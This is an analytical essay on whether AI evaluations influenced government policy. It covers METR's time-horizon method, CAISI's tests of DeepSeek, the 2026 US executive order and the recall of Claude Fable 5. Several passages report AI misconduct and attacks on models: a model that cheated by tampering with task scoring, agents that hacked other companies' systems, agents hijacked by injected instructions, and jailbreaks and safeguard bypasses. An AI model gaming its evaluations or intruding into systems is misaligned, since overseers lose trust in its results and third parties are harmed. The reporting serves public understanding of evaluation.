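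In its comment to the White House, METR in turn quoted the report's 2025 edition on the growing use of AI to build AI, and on how little anyone had studied the effect on the pace of progress. METR added its own finding that AI systems had matched the 37th percentile of human experts on a set of AI research tasks. This is a documented case of someone putting the report in front of a government, but the White House did not cite the report in the Action Plan.

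There is little other public evidence that a government based a specific decision on the report. The report makes no policy recommendations, so officials would struggle to cite one they had followed. Any influence is more likely to be on how officials think. For example, a minister who has read it may take AI agents more seriously without anyone recording why.

### The international network of institutes

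The institutes also work together directly. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, and the United States launched a network of their institutes. Its members first met in San Francisco that November.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes presented their first joint test at that meeting. They tested Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, on its academic knowledge, its use of several languages and its tendency to make things up. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The aim was mostly to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get comparable results. That is useful to know before governments rely on each other's evaluations, but it doesn't give ministers a policy decision to make. The assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI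 is closer to something a government could act on, because it concerns what a particular new model can do.

At the end of 2025, the network adopted a new name that drops the word "safety" and fits its main work of comparing testing methods.

The institutes' best chance to shape a summit text was in Paris in February 2025. In Seoul, governments and companies had agreed to develop shared thresholds for when an AI system's capabilities pose "severe risks", and the Centre for Future Generations expected them to confirm the thresholds in Paris. Setting them would have depended heavily on the kind of testing the institutes do. But the Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". No national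 rule is known to be based on the network's joint tests.

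## Did METR's time-horizon measurements change policy?

METR's best-known finding is that AI models can complete longer and longer tasks. The chart that shows this has changed how journalists, investors and forecasters talk about AI, and it has reached governments through the International AI Safety Report. It appears to have influenced how officials think about AI rather than their specific decisions. The time-horizon figure would also be hard to write into a rule because of how METR measures it.

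### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, although people often mistake the horizon for how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

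The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes about eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades 30 times faster.

METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to measure how long the tasks take. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR set the length of each task at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, and used its researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no such times. About half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed, so the times for those tasks come only from the people who finished.

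Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with automatic scoring of every run as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model succeeds, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the two logarithms cancel and $\sigma(0)=0.5$, so $h$ is the task length at which $p$ is 50%.

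Suppose a model attempts tasks of three lengths, ten times each, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successful runs | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 1 hour | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 4 hours | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |

A curve with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 1 fits these results exactly. With natural logarithms and $\beta$ = 1, the formula simplifies to $p=h/(h+t)$, which for the four-hour tasks is 60/(60 + 240), or 0.2. The model's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so the invented model's fourfold gap is roughly realistic.

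The time a task takes a human is a rather loose guide to how difficult it is for a model. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every one-hour task.

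### Results up to November 2026

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or slightly more than tripled each year. Growth has been faster since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), using METR's data as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days for that period, or roughly sevenfold growth a year.

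The best models soon became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month with a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Researchers who project the trend forward leave out models measured above that level, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does.

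In June, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It examined tasks relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

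### Why a regulator would struggle to use the number

If a law put extra duties on every model with a 50% horizon above 24 hours, the regulator might not be able to tell which models it covered. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the model could have been well below the threshold or far above it. METR's David Rein said that "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

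The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has little data on where its success rate drops below 50%. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

The regulator would also need a rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats, because GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt from the law on METR's lowest figure and covered on either of the others. Suppose the invented model also passed three more of its ten four-hour runs by tampering with the scoring program. If METR counts those runs as failures, the horizon stays at one hour. If it counts them as successes, the model has passed five of the ten runs, and the refitted curve crosses 50% at about two and a half hours. The worry is realistic,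 since Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Even if the scoring rule were settled, the estimates could still change. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 in March 2026 after correcting a statistical mistake. A regulation with a 13-hour threshold would have covered the model in February and exempted it in March, even though the model had not changed.

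A law would also have to define who counts as a skilled human. When METR timed people on its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio held for longer work, a 24-hour task for a contractor would take a maintainer between 80 minutes and five hours. METR mostly uses people who are new to the task, which makes the comparison fair because the AI agents are new to it too, but an employer or a regulator may care more about the maintainer's time.

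The choice of a 50% success rate is also a convention. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't show whether a model is reliable. METR answers that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that it would need many more tasks to measure the horizon at 99%. This is a good defence of the trend, but a legal threshold depends on the length of the horizon. A model with a 24-hour horizon at 50% would probably have a horizon of four to six hours at 80%.

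Equal steps along the scale also don't mean equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a regulator set duties at each tenfold increase, the gains in ability between them would be uneven.

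Any fixed threshold would also soon be out of date. If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days and a bill takes a year to pass, the best models when it passes will have about seven times the horizon of the best models when it was introduced. METR also doesn't measure every model. In the summer of 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the result depends partly on how well the testers set the model up. If legal duties depended on that result, a developer would have a reason to prefer a poor setup, because it would lower the measured horizon.

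### Benchmark tasks and real work

All these problems would remain even if METR measured its tasks perfectly. The law would presumably target what models can do in the world, but most of METR's tasks are about software, so an official worried about pathogens would learn little from a model's debugging score. METR itself expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

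METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they don't involve working with other people. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes too far when it argues that, because the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of human testers is small and biased, we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. Even METR's messier tasks were still fairly neat, though, so this test can't rule out slower progress on real work.

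OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished real research tasks at the company without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. By that measure, the 50% horizon was only a few hours in October, while METR's lowest figure for an OpenAI model in June was over 11 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that extrapolations of the METR chart badly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right about AI's current level of practical ability, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still fast progress. OpenAI's figures are also self-reported.

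METR has tried measures closer to what officials care about. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human get the same improvement for the same money. The AI is better value below that budget and the human above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, allowing each run up to $10,000, and estimated horizons between zero and $3,300. Officials can interpret a budget more easily than a task length, but METR's estimate of the human cost was very uncertain and relied heavily on interviews with two contributors.

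A reporting duty would suit these measures better than a threshold, because nobody would have to decide in advance which number is dangerous. OpenAI says governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Regulators could then follow a trend across several imperfect measures and look more closely when they all rise.

### Journalists, investors and forecasters

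The chart reached the public quickly, but people did not always interpret it correctly. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many readers of the original study thought it confirmed that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. If anything, the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. By February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* was describing days when the whole tech world seemed to be waiting for the chart's next update.

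The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that investors were studying METR's time-horizon chart just as closely, and said it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration that the chart was holding up the global stock market. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture-capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on, and cited METR's doubling time. Some of this use was symbolic, since many people looked at the chart to confirm what they already believed.

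Forecasters have used the measure more carefully, and it has led them to revise their forecasts of AI progress both up and down. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, but used METR's data in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) to conclude that progress was only somewhat faster than before. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon. Within weeks, METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 convinced her that this was much too low. The measure clearly changed both forecasts, but neither forecaster was making policy.

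### Officials and governments

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest case of the measure reaching officials. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's chair and two of its lead writers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained why they had issued an early update for policymakers. They cited "one study" which found that the best systems' 50% horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD back the report, so METR's result reached many governments. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the report.

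This is conceptual use, since the update was meant to change how officials understood the speed of progress. It is harder to tell whether the time horizon affected their understanding. Bengio and colleagues also cited three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, and scores on all three had risen sharply that year. Even without METR's study, a minister would have read that AI was improving fast. METR added a measure of how much work AI could do on its own, in units that a minister already understands.

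METR's time-horizon measurements had no visible instrumental influence on the White House's AI Action Plan, which left out METR's request to measure long autonomous tasks. Advocates outside government have used METR's time-horizon chart. The Center for AI Policy, for example, has used it to argue for safeguards against misuse. This is substantiating use, because the group wanted such rules anyway.

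For a while, politicians on either side of an argument about AI could have cited METR, because some of its other work supported a calmer view than its time-horizon measurements did. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. Much of the coverage of METR's work that summer, by Reuters, CNBC and others, was about this trial. METR has since said that newer models do speed programmers up.

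### Did the chart speed up AI development?

Some people in AI safety think the chart did more harm than good. One of them, who built a task for METR's test set, focuses on whose decisions it informs. AI safety researchers use it to plan their work, but the best-known articles about it give little space to safety, and investors have cited it as a reason to put more money into AI. Companies and investors gain from faster progress, while everyone else bears much of the risk. On this view, even an accurate measurement makes things worse if it helps the industry more than the public.

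The critic also compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip companies came to treat this as a schedule, and invested enough to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to. AI companies could treat the time horizon the same way. The critic prefers evaluations that imply what a developer should do, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model, but allows that governments may be learning something useful from the chart.

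One researcher on the original paper, speaking personally, has defended its publication, arguing that the public learned much more from it than AI companies did. The companies already believed that AI might soon be able to improve itself, and were openly working towards this, but the public did not believe it. The researcher hadn't seen the signs they would expect if the chart were mainly driving investment: companies asking METR how to make their models more autonomous, business customers choosing models by time horizon, and company plans including time-horizon targets such as 16 hours. METR had also tried to avoid starting a race by not publishing a leaderboard and not colouring the chart by company.

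The critic is right that investors used the chart. The Indian Express also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's scores, which is some evidence of a race. It is much less clear that METR caused extra spending. Investors could also see the companies' revenue and try the products, and better models would have raised both investment and the time horizon. The same confounder makes it hard to credit evaluations with changes in policy.

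The defence is strongest on what the companies already knew. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024, three months before METR published the chart, so at least one company was already pursuing the methods behind much of the later growth. OpenAI now has its own data on real research tasks, which is more useful to it than METR's benchmark. As for customers, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please! after the Mythos result, argued that a new record alone would not persuade American companies to hand work over to AI.

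The benefit to the public is less certain. Many people have heard that AI is improving exponentially, but a good number of them misunderstood what METR had measured. The researcher also counted METR's conversations with policymakers among the benefits. Those conversations may well have helped, but the Action Plan is a poor example of that.

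## How much say does the US testing centre have in federal AI policy?

CAISI has had little visible say in federal AI policy, although the White House cares much more about testing than it did in 2025. In June 2026 President Trump set up a government review of frontier models, and in September AI companies promised him that outside auditors would check their systems. But he left the main decisions about testing to security officials and the companies, so government testing can gain influence without CAISI gaining any.

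### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. In its first report, published in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking.

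The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In one test, CAISI gave AI agents a task and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from it. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

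Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He was using it to support an existing position (a "substantiating" use), because the administration already wanted American AI to dominate when it ordered the evaluation.

CAISI's next major report on DeepSeek was less convenient for him. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the company's new model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap appeared mostly on benchmarks DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public.

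| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| CAISI's overall score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

CAISI calculated the overall score with a method from exam marking called item response theory. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model completes the task is

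$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, so its odds are $3^{460/200}$, or about 12.5 times, higher. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 75%.

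In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model matched DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. CAISI published this result even though it was inconvenient. It had also committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

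The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* still said CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's chart seemed to show the American lead growing, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady gap. These findings may be more compatible than they seem, because CAISI's report also says the American lead tends to be about eight months. If both countries' models are improving faster and faster, the gap in points will grow even if the lead in months stays the same.

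### Did the bans on DeepSeek rely on these tests?

The first federal restrictions on DeepSeek can't have relied on CAISI's evaluations of its models. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that a Pentagon agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight months before CAISI published the first of those evaluations. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also barred DeepSeek from government devices.

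Congress then put bans into the annual defence act for fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes one that stops the Defense Department from using AI from DeepSeek, or from countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records another ban for the intelligence agencies' systems. A ban on a whole country's AI doesn't depend on test results, so it would cover even a Chinese model that resisted every hijacking attempt.

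The broadest order came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June 2026 and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* dates it to 24 July, though DHS only made it public in October. Mullin could have read both of CAISI's reports by either date, so the timing is consistent with the claim that they influenced him but doesn't prove it.

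However, most of Mullin's reasons had little to do with CAISI's tests. His main concern was that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the government has wide powers to demand it, and that prompts from American officials could give China "actionable intelligence". CAISI would not have learned this by testing V4 Pro, because it ran its own copy of the model on cloud servers instead of using DeepSeek's service. DHS also mentioned research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, as well as security flaws found through "forensic analyses", whose source MeriTalk does not give.

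The closest match is a warning that DeepSeek's models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. CAISI had found that the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. But this is a common complaint about Chinese models, and an official could have made it without reading the report. Agent hijacking was CAISI's more distinctive finding, and probably the more useful one for an agency that might let an AI agent read its email, but neither CyberScoop nor MeriTalk lists it among the reasons for the order.

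CAISI could still have advised officials privately. Mullin's order followed a review by the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which assesses risky suppliers. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence also issued orders against DeepSeek but gave no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes their concern that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap and competitive. That agrees with CAISI's finding about V4 Pro's price, but the chairmen had also discussed the subject directly with companies that used Chinese models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash.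 They warned that future Chinese models might have functions that ordinary security evaluations miss, a concern that a good test result would do little to address.

There is no sign that any export rule relied on the DeepSeek evaluations either. CAISI may eventually have more influence over what the government buys, since NIST has announced an agreement for the centre to support evaluation when federal agencies procure AI.

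### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed the White House because it could carry out cyberattacks. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that Mythos and similar models had thrown the administration's hands-off approach to AI "into disarray". Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing on 21 May, but postponed it and signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary government review of new models, lasting up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers.

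Thirty days is long enough for serious testing, such as METR's time-horizon evaluations, but might not be long enough for a developer to fix a serious problem and have the model retested.

The order made government testing more important, but it did not clearly make CAISI more important. It was a victory for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

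There is little public evidence that an evaluation persuaded Trump to sign the order. CAISI may well have tested Mythos before 2 June, since it had worked with Anthropic since the Biden administration, and UK AISI did test it. But Anthropic could also tell officials about the model's abilities itself. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that in May the company gave its members one of the first live demonstrations of Mythos to Congress, showing it finding software vulnerabilities. The demonstration isn't evidence of what the White House knew, but it does show that Anthropic was not waiting for evaluators to inform policymakers.

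Evaluators may also have mattered by making Anthropic's claim more credible. A company has a reason to exaggerate what its product can do, and this administration was already hostile to Anthropic. Officials who distrusted the company might have believed the same claim from a government laboratory. If so, CAISI or UK AISI helped turn Anthropic's disclosure into policy. This is plausible, but it is a guess about private conversations.

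Comparing the text that Trump declined to sign on 21 May with the one he signed 12 days later could help settle the question. If officials received a test result in between and then rewrote the passage it concerned, that would be nearly conclusive evidence of the centre's influence. The NSA director's authority over which models to review is weak evidence, because officials worried about hacking would probably have granted it whether they heard about Mythos from CAISI, Anthropic or the newspapers.

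Later decisions suggest that CAISI had little influence. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also reported that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" part in the new voluntary standards. Both can be true, because CAISI can do most of the technical work while others decide how to act on the results.

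### Would heavy testing slow American AI?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until earlier in 2026, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. His objection therefore applies to both CAISI and the NSA. It has some merit even on security grounds. A model that can find vulnerabilities also helps defenders fix them, as the House Committee on Homeland Security concluded from the Mythos demonstration. Defenders can't use a model to patch their systems while they wait for its release.

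CAISI estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, a full 30-day review would use up about an eighth of that lead in public releases. It would reduce the lead in the underlying technology by less, since developers can continue their research while they wait. A voluntary review limited to 30 days therefore seems a modest burden to accept in order to find out whether a model can break into a power station.

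Sacks would have a stronger case if reviews took longer than planned, or if companies felt unable to refuse them. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might change their release plans if they feared that national-security officials would judge a model too risky. Such changes could cause more delay than the tests themselves.

OpenAI sided with CAISI. In the same week as the order, it published a policy blueprint asking the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies. A new group would have to build both from scratch, probably by hiring some of the same people.

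This is a good argument, but OpenAI is not neutral. CAISI cannot block a release and depends on companies for access, so a developer would prefer it to an intelligence agency with close links to the president. OpenAI's support also shows that developers didn't find CAISI's tests burdensome enough to want to be rid of them.

### CAISI loses two directors and stops publishing

The White House had intervened in CAISI before the order. In April 2026 it forced out Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. According to the Associated Press, the centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is filling in.

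White House officials also told the centre to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order. In surviving copies of NIST's announcement, Fall calls independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications".

Cairncross was among the officials who imposed the June halt on publication, which was to last while the administration put the order into effect. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies, so its findings could still reach officials, but Congress, other researchers and the public could not check them.

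CAISI's halt in publishing has continued even though at least part of the reason for it has ended. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it had still not released the document. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Without access to the framework, outsiders can't tell which results should worry officials or how officials should respond.

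The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House will answer to Cairncross and Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed in October. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run CAISI six months earlier, which would date their involvement to about April, before the order. The Commerce official's account makes the change sound friendlier than the Wall Street Journal's June report, which described officials who resented Cairncross's growing influence. Both accounts come from people with a stake in who controls the centre.

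### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the day Trump ordered the change from "artificial" to "super" intelligence, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems did what their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

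The specific wording of the promise about hacking suggests that it responds to recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems. Those reports could explain it without a CAISI finding. The promise about auditors is closer to what independent evaluators had wanted, but the accord is voluntary and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

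The accord also leaves CAISI's job less clear. Logan Koepke, of the civil-rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the largest companies were setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. CAISI could do work that private auditors can't, such as testing a model against classified information about weapons. The government could also have CAISI check the auditors' work, though it has not announced a plan to do so.

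Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from CAISI. The force is also supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, a role that overlaps with CAISI's duty to be the industry's main contact for testing.

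### Independence and access to the president

Critics think CAISI is losing its independence. Some told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that the administration is treating the safety of AI models as a national-security matter for the president to settle in private, and so neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

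Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. They have a point. CAISI had little influence over the decisions on Mythos from inside NIST, and a tester who works for Kratsios or Cairncross is more likely to be present when such decisions are made. Kratsios also told a House hearing in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and he is now well placed to ask for them. But the three officials are to answer to him and Cairncross, while Clayton, who leads the new force, reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, so an office in the White House doesn't guarantee the attention of whoever is making the decision.

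The halt in publication matters more than the change in who oversees CAISI. UK AISI also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, but it still publishes its findings, so outsiders can compare ministers' claims with them. In May 2026, when CAISI still published its assessments, it could report that a Chinese model was cheaper than its American rival. If CAISI found something equally awkward now, the White House could keep it secret.

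Congress could give the centre some protection by writing it into law. In June, the House science committee unanimously approved the bill that would do this for CAISI. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety.

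At the July hearing, the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, argued for urgency by citing OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, FedScoop reported. His evidence for a government testing centre therefore came from a developer. The bill would mostly let CAISI continue its current work, with more security and a little more money. Transformer doubts that money alone would give the centre the authority it needs.

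## What decided the US restrictions on Claude Fable 5?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his executive order on testing, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. A technical finding from Amazon, not from CAISI or an independent evaluator, prompted this. CAISI seems to have mattered more over the next 18 days, while officials worked out what Anthropic had to fix before the models could return.

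### Release, recall and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

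On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon also gave officials a report describing how its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency replied that it was possible to strip away the safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

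An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

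On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### Two accounts of one Friday

Officials and Anthropic disagree about almost everything they said to each other on 12 June. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and their accounts appear in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, by then a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version under his own name in a post that Tom's Hardware reported.

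| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic did not honour the executive order | Officials had explicitly approved the release of Fable |
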